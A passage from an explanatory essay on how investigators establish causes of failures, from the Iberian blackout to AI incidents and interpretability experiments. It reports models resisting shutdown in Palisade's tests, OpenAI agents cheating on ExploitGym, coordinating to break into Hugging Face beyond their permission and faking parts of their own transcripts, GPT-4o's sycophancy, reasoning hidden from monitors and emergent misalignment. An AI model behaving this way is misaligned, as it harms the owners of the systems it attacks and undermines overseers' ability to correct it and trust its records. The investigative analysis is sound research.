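Investigators can test contributing factors one by one, which is the best reply to the remaining worry that a list of factors explains too little because nothing on it can be wrong. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel also tested inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning, which slows changes in a grid's frequency. Some commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, since solar panels have no spinning parts, but even with much more of it, the simulated grid still fell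 out of step with the rest of Europe. The panel could therefore report that the inertia explanation failed a test that the reactive power explanation passed, without naming a single root cause.

Testing one factor at a time can be misleading when factors interact. For example, deleting only one of the two malicious instructions that the AI agent received changed nothing. Investigators can find such pairs by testing combinations, but twenty factors already make 190 pairs. The tests also depend on the simulator. The panel recommended that European operators save a common model of the grid immediately after any major event, which would make later simulations more reliable.

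The factors Leveson cares about most are the hardest to test. An investigator can simulate a grid with more reactors, but not one whose regulator had approved the new rule a year earlier, because that also requires guessing what companies would have done in the meantime. Findings about these factors have to rest on documents, interviews and comparison with other countries, and confidence in them should usually be lower.

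A long list also lets interested parties choose which factors to stress. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute, highlights more than a hundred manual switching actions by grid operators that morning and the unusually small number of large generators available to control voltage. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations, paid for the review. EPRI based it on the panel's earlier factual report and data from the two companies, and disclaims any opinion about causation. The review's observations may all be correct, but its key observations omit the panel's finding that some conventional power stations underperformed.

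### Grading each link

An explanation of an accident that has several causal links needs a confidence grade for each link. Suppose investigators are 99 per cent sure that a fuel tank exploded and, given that it did, 60 per cent sure that a short circuit ignited it. They can be only 59 per cent sure of both. A single grade for the whole explanation would understate their confidence in the explosion or overstate their confidence in the short circuit. The NTSB avoided this by wording the two findings separately.

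A cause described as "most likely" or "most probable" can also have a probability below 50 per cent. If four possible causes have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the first is the most likely, but there is a 60 per cent chance that the real cause is one of the others. SpaceX could therefore have been right to rank a material defect first even if a defect was probably not the cause. If NASA's five explanations for the broken strut were equally credible, and exactly one was right, each would have a probability of 20 per cent, but the broader claim that the strut failed would still deserve high confidence.

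When several factors combine to cause a failure, as the cold and the scratch did in the jug, confidence in one doesn't have to reduce confidence in the others. Investigators could be 90 per cent sure that automatic reactors would have prevented the blackout, and also 90 per cent sure that it would not have happened if renewable plants had responded to voltage.

Accident reports rarely define their terms as the IPCC does. NASA's summary of the CRS-7 investigation calls the possible causes of the broken strut "credible" but none of them "most probable", then near the end rates them as "probable". It gives no number for any of these words. The simplified tree of causes that the Iberian panel showed to journalists has no grades, so a reader can see that the narrow voltage margin and the manually operated reactors both contributed, but not which the panel was surer about.

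## Logs and re-runs in investigations of AI failures

Companies investigating failures of their AI systems rely on recordings and reconstruction tests, much as accident boards do, but they can often re-run the failed system itself. Re-running helps only if they kept the right records and can tell a real effect from chance. Investigators in 2025 and 2026 had trouble with both.

### Three faults at once

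In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 per cent of its requests at first. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to the way they spread traffic between servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent.
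- On 25 August engineers deployed a faulty setting on one type of chip. Models running there occasionally produced absurd tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

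Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not reveal a single cause. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request misrouted, while others noticed nothing. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too, so a few users were badly affected. The compiler fault's behaviour also changed with unrelated details, including whether the engineers had turned on debugging tools.

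Anthropic's routine tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Rare faults are also hard to detect with such tests. For example, a healthy system might get 90 per cent of 1,000 test questions right. A fault that reached 0.8 per cent of requests and spoiled half of those answers would lower the score by about 0.4 points, but chance alone typically moves it by about 1 point. If the fault reached 16 per cent of requests, the drop would be about 7 points and easy to notice, provided the test questions went through the same servers as the users' requests. Anthropic has since said that it will test its live systems continuously.

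The evidence for the three faults differs in kind.

| Fault | How Anthropic established it | What the postmortem leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Counted them and corrected the routing | Why those servers answered short requests worse |
| Stray characters | Found the faulty setting and reversed it | Why the setting favoured those tokens |
| Compiler fault | Reproduced it in a small program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor | Whether it affected Sonnet 4 |

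Confidence in the compiler fault also varies by model. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and had user reports consistent with it for Opus 3. It tried at length to reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 and failed, but reversed the change as a precaution. Anthropic had sounded more certain in earlier notices. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice from 9 September that describes two resolved faults and lists Sonnet 4, without qualification, among the models affected by the second. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that on 12 September the company added Opus 3 to the affected models and ten minutes later announced that it had identified the root causes.

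The compiler fault's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished and added a workaround. In August 2025 they thought they had fixed the root cause, so they removed the workaround. This exposed users to a second, deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding. The failure had stopped after the workaround was added even though a cause remained, so the end of a failure is weak evidence that investigators have understood it.

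### What a rollback proves

OpenAI also ended a failure before it could explain the cause. On 28 April 2025, three days after releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the company began restoring the previous version. According to its follow-up account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had already edited the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation) to reduce the flattery while it prepared the rollback.

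A rollback removes a whole update at once. If the old version flatters people less than the new one under the same system prompt, something in the update contributed to the flattery. That conclusion is strong and enough to justify the rollback. Users' impressions around the rollback are weaker evidence, because the system prompt was also edited and both changes could have improved the answers. Testing both versions on the same questions with the same prompt would separate these effects.

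The rollback can't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI listed changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. These three changes allow eight combinations, and the rollback compares only two, all and none. OpenAI suspected a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. This is plausible because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, users may reward answers for being agreeable instead of correct. To test it, OpenAI would have to train a version without only that reward and compare it with the original update. This would show only whether the reward mattered, and OpenAI would still need experiments inside the network to find out what the reward had changed.

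OpenAI also didn't measure sycophancy in the tests it used to decide whether to release the update. A few expert testers had said the new version felt slightly off, but its other test results looked good. Without a rate of sycophancy from before the release, nobody could say how much the update had increased it.

### The controlled re-run

Because chance affects what a model writes, reproducing a failure once proves little. In a controlled re-run, the investigator repeats the original conditions many times and records the failure rate, P1. They then change one factor, repeat the test just as often, and record the new rate, P0. If the two rates differ by more than chance would produce, the factor had an effect. Confounding isn't a problem, because the investigator sets the factor. Unlike climate scientists, the investigator can measure P0 on the real system.

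A 2025 dispute shows how much such tests can settle. Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it prevented it in 7 of 100.

For two sets of n runs, the standard error of the difference between the rates is:

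√[P1(1 − P1)/n + P0(1 − P0)/n]

The observed difference is 72 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 points and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 63 to 81, so chance can't explain it. The fraction of attributable risk (FAR) for leaving the instruction out is 1 − 7/79, or 0.91. If the instruction never provokes resistance, it would have prevented about 91 per cent of the cases in which o3 resisted without it.

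People argued mostly about the remaining 7 runs, in which o3 seemed to disobey a direct order. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested that ambiguous instructions could explain this. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same test and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they then stated in the instructions that the shutdown took priority, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

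This is good evidence that the instructions mattered, but it has two limits. A model that never resists in 100 runs could still have a true resistance rate as high as 3 per cent. The new wording also both removed an ambiguity and gave a firmer order. A model with some inclination to stay switched on might comply with a firmer order too, so the result doesn't show whether the earlier resistance came from the ambiguity or from such an inclination.

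Palisade replied by testing more models and wordings in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, still sometimes resisted shutdown when explicitly told not to interfere, at rates of up to 97 per cent. Clearer and stronger instructions changed the rates, as did wording that suggested self-preservation. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, even though developers usually put their most important rules there.

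I think both sides were largely right about what they measured. Unclear priorities explain much of the resistance in the original test, but they can't explain all of it across the later models. Neither set of experiments shows that any model wanted to survive, because the rate of resistance would rise whether wording about survival triggered a drive or led a model to continue a familiar kind of story.

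### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

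These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report covered the whole episode, including the company's response, but OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July.

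The two accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass their tests by cheating, but differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The difference matters for prevention because keeping solutions off the internet would remove only the first motive.

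METR's best evidence is that the agents already had something close to the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read a paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and fail anyone who had not used the intended flaw. Many had also concluded that their tasks were impossible. An agent that believed this would gain little from another copy of the answer but would have good reason to study the scorer. OpenAI's version in fact included no such check, and METR thinks the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

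METR also had an AI model label the motives of the 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
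| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Because 97 and 89 are so close, the table alone barely supports METR's reading. When the labelling model had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned interest in the scorer to about 60 and interest in solutions or other attempts to about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it describes the two motives as often ambiguous, since an agent might want records of other attempts to see how the scorer had treated them. If 15 of the 60 labels were wrong and belonged in the other group, the two groups would be about the same size. I therefore have moderate confidence in METR's ranking of the motives, and much more in its finding that interest in the scorer was widespread.

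#### Causes behind the motive

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that keep working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. Its evidence is strongest for the impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of all 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

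An unsolved task is not the same as an impossible one, though. METR reports that ExploitGym's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks could not be solved as intended. Either models passed some of those tasks by other means, or the estimate is too high.

OpenAI also found that the models involved cheated and probed the surrounding computer systems more as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. For example, one agent was rewarded for copying a hidden program that it was supposed to recreate. Such rewards could well have taught the models the habit, but OpenAI reports only a trend and a plausible mechanism. A controlled test would train the same model again without those rewards. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not allow it to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to cooperate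 in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from each other, but METR could not pursue this either.

OpenAI ran one comparison afterwards, using a test it built of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The test changed the prompt and the software together, so it can't show which of them mattered. A measure can also suppress a failure without acting on its cause, as when a sprinkler puts out a fire started by faulty wiring.

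METR could not test its explanation by re-running the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had encrypted the model and restricted access to it for safety, and said that its own researchers could not access it. This removed the chief advantage of studying a learned system, which is that investigators can re-run it.

#### How complete and independent the evidence was

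METR checked whether its records were complete by drawing random messages from the message board and searching the agents' transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. This method would suit many investigations. On its second visit to OpenAI, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR could trace only 3 of 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found 6. After METR told OpenAI that it might be missing important events, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. METR then traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and another 6 to a likely author.

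The extra transcripts changed the findings by showing METR, for the first time, that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain faked outputs. All the fakes that METR found were small, obvious experiments, but more convincing ones would have been harder to find. Investigators of AI failures therefore have to check whether the system edited its own logs, a check that flight recorders do not need.

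OpenAI seems to disagree. It writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, while METR found altered outputs in transcripts that METR took to be the true record. OpenAI may mean the deletion of earlier entries, which METR never saw succeed, or its monitors may use other logs, but neither organization's account resolves this.

The two investigations also overlap, so where they agree, they provide less evidence than two independent investigations would. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI supplied METR's data, drew on METR's findings, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It says that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced its judgement in drafting, though it stands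 by its conclusions.

### Written reasoning as testimony

Much of the evidence about these agents' motives comes from their written reasoning, or *chain of thought*. Investigators can treat it as a first-hand account that may be mistaken about the agent's motives or deliberately misleading.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a loophole earned the reward. The models learned to use the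 loophole on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

The testimony still has some value despite these results. A model can follow a hint without writing out any steps, so it has little need to mention the hint. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models have much more difficulty hiding their intentions when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. An attack that hundreds of agents planned over several days is more like one of these hard tasks than like following a hint.

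How a company trains a model also affects how openly it reasons. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide its bad behaviour. METR reports that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, which may be why the agents in July 2026 wrote so freely. They wrote plainly about their plans to deceive the scorer, and METR found no sign that they disguised their reasoning to do so. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." That is strong evidence that the agent knew it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, because the statement is self-incriminating and nothing had prompted a confession.

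An absence of incriminating statements is much weaker evidence. METR's searches found few agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, and only three to six that considered alerting a person, none of which did. Records of the agents' actions can support the finding that none tried to alert anyone. But agents that wrote nothing about hiding from people might still have had that aim, since the hint experiments show that models often leave out things that influenced them.

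Investigators also have to interpret what the agents wrote. The agents used a clipped shorthand, and METR marks several passages it could not understand. Many transcripts run to millions of tokens, so METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

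Readers can check even less, because OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts and METR had to paraphrase others. The essay *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning.

The shutdown dispute suggests a better use for this kind of evidence. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read Gemini's reasoning, formed a hypothesis about what it was trying to do, and then changed the instructions to see whether its behaviour changed as predicted. Their confidence in the hypothesis could rest on how often the behaviour occurred under each version of the instructions, rather than on the reasoning.

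### What incident records lack

Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain enough information to identify a cause. Ezell and colleagues explain that reporting is voluntary, so companies usually leave out sensitive material such as the chain of thought. They ask developers to keep logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. When their paper was written, a draft European code of practice required companies to report the chain of events and analyse root causes, but regulators had not said how to do the analysis or what information to base it on.

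Even a company's own investigators, or outsiders it has invited in, can lack important records:

| Question | Record that would help | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system see and do? | Full inputs, outputs and tool results | Privacy rules limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read |
| In what order? | A time for every action | The transcripts METR received had only approximate start and end times |
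| Is this behaviour new? | A failure rate from before the change | OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in GPT-4o |
| Would it happen again? | The exact model and its settings | METR could not run the main model |

Investigators can sometimes fill gaps in the record. METR estimated when each action took place from moments when an agent happened to look up the time, and checked the method against exact times for 20 actions. Other gaps are deliberate. Anthropic's limits protect its users, because giving every investigator the full conversations would expose people who had nothing to do with the failure.

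Records should also include the rules that applied at the time. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a customer-service agent for food delivery whose instructions on refunds and other matters keep changing. They judge each failure against the instructions that applied when it happened. They also separate the model's errors from faults in its instructions, tools and surrounding software, which was not possible from the first complaints about Claude. An AI model does this sorting, so its classifications need checking too.

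Few companies have allowed enough time for a full investigation. METR had six days at OpenAI, but according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the root causes, which could take weeks or months.

The public record contains almost nothing about staff decisions. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response and says it is reviewing its procedures separately. METR's agreement excluded the question, though Leveson would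 probably have started there. The public still doesn't know what the staff understood about the agents or why they let the run continue.

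## Experiments inside neural networks

The rollback of GPT-4o couldn't show what the update had changed inside the network. To find that out, investigators have to alter the network's internal workings while it runs and see how its output changes. They can read and overwrite every number in the network, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

### Activations and features

A network's weights stay fixed after training, but its *activations*, the numbers it calculates for a particular input, change with every prompt. Most language models calculate them in a series of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* move information between tokens, and then a block of artificial neurons processes each token's information separately.

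A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or sarcasm. They can find these with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of features while using only a few at a time. People then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

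### Patching a small circuit

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates it with an imaginary *circuit*, a set of parts that together produce a behaviour. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two parts of the network. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer promotes "Prize" when both words are present.

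The investigator also needs a prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour, say "green table". They run the network on both prompts, save the activations and then patch activations from either run into the other.

*Noising* puts an activation from "green table" into the run on "Nobel Peace". If the investigator replaces the head's output, the neuron receives "green" with "Peace" and stops promoting "Prize". Replacing the neuron's output has the same effect, so the head and the neuron are both necessary in this comparison.

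*Denoising* puts an activation from the run on "Nobel Peace" into the run on "green table". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to produce "Prize", but restoring the head's output is not, because the neuron then receives "Nobel" with "table" instead of "Peace".

| Patched part | Does noising remove "Prize"? | Does denoising produce "Prize"? |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Nobel" at the input | Yes | No |
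| The word "Peace" at the input | Yes | No |
| The head's output | Yes | No |
| The neuron's output | Yes | Yes |
| Anything else | No | No |

The neuron's saved output already depends on the head, which had sent it "Nobel", so someone who tried only denoising might wrongly conclude that the head was irrelevant. Similarly, the refund step in Shah's customer-support agent was enough to move the money, though the run had gone wrong earlier.

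The result also depends on the second prompt. If it were "green Peace", restoring the head's output would produce "Prize", because "Peace" is already in the prompt. The head would then be sufficient, although the circuit hasn't changed. Patching finds only the parts that handle the difference between the two prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden and misses any that treat both as political leaders.

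*Ablation* needs no second prompt. The investigator replaces an activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. This tests necessity, as noising does, but less precisely, because the activation may also carry unrelated information, such as that the text is in English, and removing that could break the behaviour too. Setting an activation to zero can also put the network in a state that no real input produces. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, treats this as an inherent flaw of zero ablation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that how researchers corrupt the prompt and how they measure the effect can change the conclusion. Investigators should therefore report both choices, and a finding that holds across several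 versions of the test deserves more confidence.

### Backup parts

Some networks contain backups that make an important part look unimportant. In one well-studied task, a network reads that John and Mary went to the store and that John gave a bottle of milk to somebody, and certain heads supply the name "Mary". When researchers ablate one of these heads, a backup head becomes active and supplies the name instead, much as Billy's rock would have hit the target if Suzy's had missed.

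Backups usually compensate for only part of the loss from ablating a head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70 per cent of it. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 10 points to the score for "Mary" would lower the score by only 3. An investigator would probably still notice the head but would badly underestimate its effect.

Denoising can help when either of two heads is sufficient, because restoring either one brings the behaviour back, while noising them one at a time would find neither. Investigators can also use *path patching*, in which a change reaches only one chosen later part of the network. They remove the head's direct contribution to the output but let the backup read the original activations, so the backup stays inactive and the score falls by the full 10 points. Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause similarly holds fixed the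 fact that Billy's rock missed the bottle, but in a neural network an investigator can carry out this step as an experiment.

### Attribution graphs

Patching works best when investigators already have an idea of where to look. Anthropic developed *attribution graphs* to suggest where to look in networks with millions of features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) first build a more readable stand-in for the network. It keeps the attention heads but replaces the neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which learns to reproduce the neurons' outputs from a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest stand-ins had 10 million features for an experimental 18-layer network and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

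A stand-in simulates the original network, and researchers can measure directly how closely it matches. The largest stand-in for the 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives about 50 per cent for full replacement.

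To study one prompt, the researchers put back whatever the stand-in gets wrong. They run the original network, freeze the attention patterns from that run, and add an error term at every layer and token:

original neurons' output = sum of the features' contributions + error

The corrected stand-in matches the original exactly on that prompt, but this is no evidence that its features are right. The error terms absorb everything the transcoder misses, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, so the match would be exact whatever the features were.

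The correction does make it possible to trace each contribution. With attention frozen, the input to a feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is:

contribution = (activation of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the less important features and group similar ones by hand. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces by 20 per cent the share of the behaviour that the graph explains.

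Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised the answer, Austin, from a similar sentence. The graph showed a shortcut of this kind, but also a two-step route in which "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin".

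The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested it on the original network. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, and the network named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the network answered "Sacramento". The second test is stronger evidence because many kinds of damage could stop a network from answering "Austin", but few would make it name the correct capital of a different state.

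### How well the graphs hold up

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the network does. In a separate summary, Anthropic warns that some of the mechanisms they found may be artefacts of the tools.

Some failures come from freezing the attention patterns. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to features for the letter B. It didn't show how the network recognised 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. Others come from error terms. When the network refused a deliberately garbled request for malicious software, the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the garbled words, because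 almost all the nodes on those words were error terms.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically. They ablated features in the original network and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ordered all the effects correctly. They also made the same change in the stand-in and the original. The two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single arrow in a graph deserves more confidence than a long chain of them.

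The graph for a simple addition problem was nearly right. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly through features for the last digits and partly through others for the approximate size of the numbers. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, it answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should likewise have given 92, but it gave 91.

Other checks are weaker than they look. The researchers applied each change up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that any effects on features before that layer agree with the graph. They also usually chose the layer where the change had the largest effect. They give most weight to changes in the network's answers, which don't have the first problem.

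*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more basic objection that matching outputs can't show that a stand-in works the same way as the original, just as a drug's effect on a mouse doesn't establish its effect on a person. The best reply is that in tests such as the Sacramento one, researchers observe the original network's response, so a stand-in with a quite different mechanism could easily fail. But the features in these tests still come from the stand-in, and the original may have no corresponding parts.

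Since 2025 the graphs have become easier to make. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for openly available models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces the work of grouping features by hand. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports graphs for two small language models with a *replacement score* of about 0.8, meaning that about 80 per cent of the prompt's influence on the output passes through features without passing through error terms. An example graph from Anthropic's 18-layer network scored 0.61, but the comparison is rough because the networks and prompts differ. A smaller error term also doesn't by itself show that the features match the original network's mechanism.

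### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have also used features to study a surprising failure. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with about 6,000 examples for each subject. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Versions trained on good advice did not show the effect, so the researchers could attribute it to the bad advice rather than to fine-tuning in general.

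To find the mechanism, the researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare activations in GPT-4o's middle layer before and after fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and *steered* the network with each one, adding the feature's pattern to the activations to strengthen it or subtracting it to weaken it. The feature with the strongest effect responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona".

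Raising this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that lowering it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the version trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. So the feature was sufficient to produce some misaligned behaviour and close to necessary in the insecure-code version, but something else must have contributed in the legal-advice version.

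A weakness of the test of sufficiency is that a large artificial increase may have effects that the increase during fine-tuning doesn't. The researchers used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less, and OpenAI concedes that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument".

Wang and colleagues suggest that the network learns many characters, including unpleasant ones, from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens an unpleasant character because that makes such advice more likely, and the character's other habits come with it. This explanation is plausible and fits some of the written reasoning of o3-mini, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" after the researchers rewarded it for bad answers. The feature may also be useful as a warning, because its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while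 tests of the network's behaviour still found no misalignment.

But the same symptom can have a different cause. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers also produced some misaligned responses, many of them close to incoherent. The toxic persona feature was not very active in those versions, so Wang and colleagues think this misalignment is probably a separate effect.

#### More than one feature

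Later work complicated the explanation. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out that the features that change most during fine-tuning need not cause the behaviour, so they estimated how much each feature raised the probability of bad answers compared with good ones. In a model trained on bad health advice, the top feature was associated with provocative political writing. Raising it in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53 per cent, more than any other feature they tested. It was also the strongest feature for making a model endorse users' beliefs when it shouldn't. An investigator who found this feature active therefore couldn't tell which of the two faults to expect.

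OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features that became *less* active. One of them is normally most active at the start of the assistant's reply, and restoring it cut misalignment to below 1 per cent in every misaligned version. But suppressing features of this kind in the original GPT-4o often did little, which suggests that they protect against misalignment and that losing them isn't enough to cause it. As with the sprinkler, fixing the problem by restoring the feature doesn't show that its absence started the problem.

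OpenAI also brought the misalignment score of the version trained on insecure code to almost zero by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code, without directly changing any feature. Different repairs can therefore work for the same failure.

The findings extend beyond GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four openly available models, and raising a single one produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. But a network may not need any particular feature. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier attempts to discourage such features during training, in which the networks learned the unwanted trait in other ways. The paper's method removes the relevant directions completely, and the trait did not return after a second pass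 through the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) explores a different explanation, based on the similarity between the training data and the resulting behaviour, as measured using the original network.

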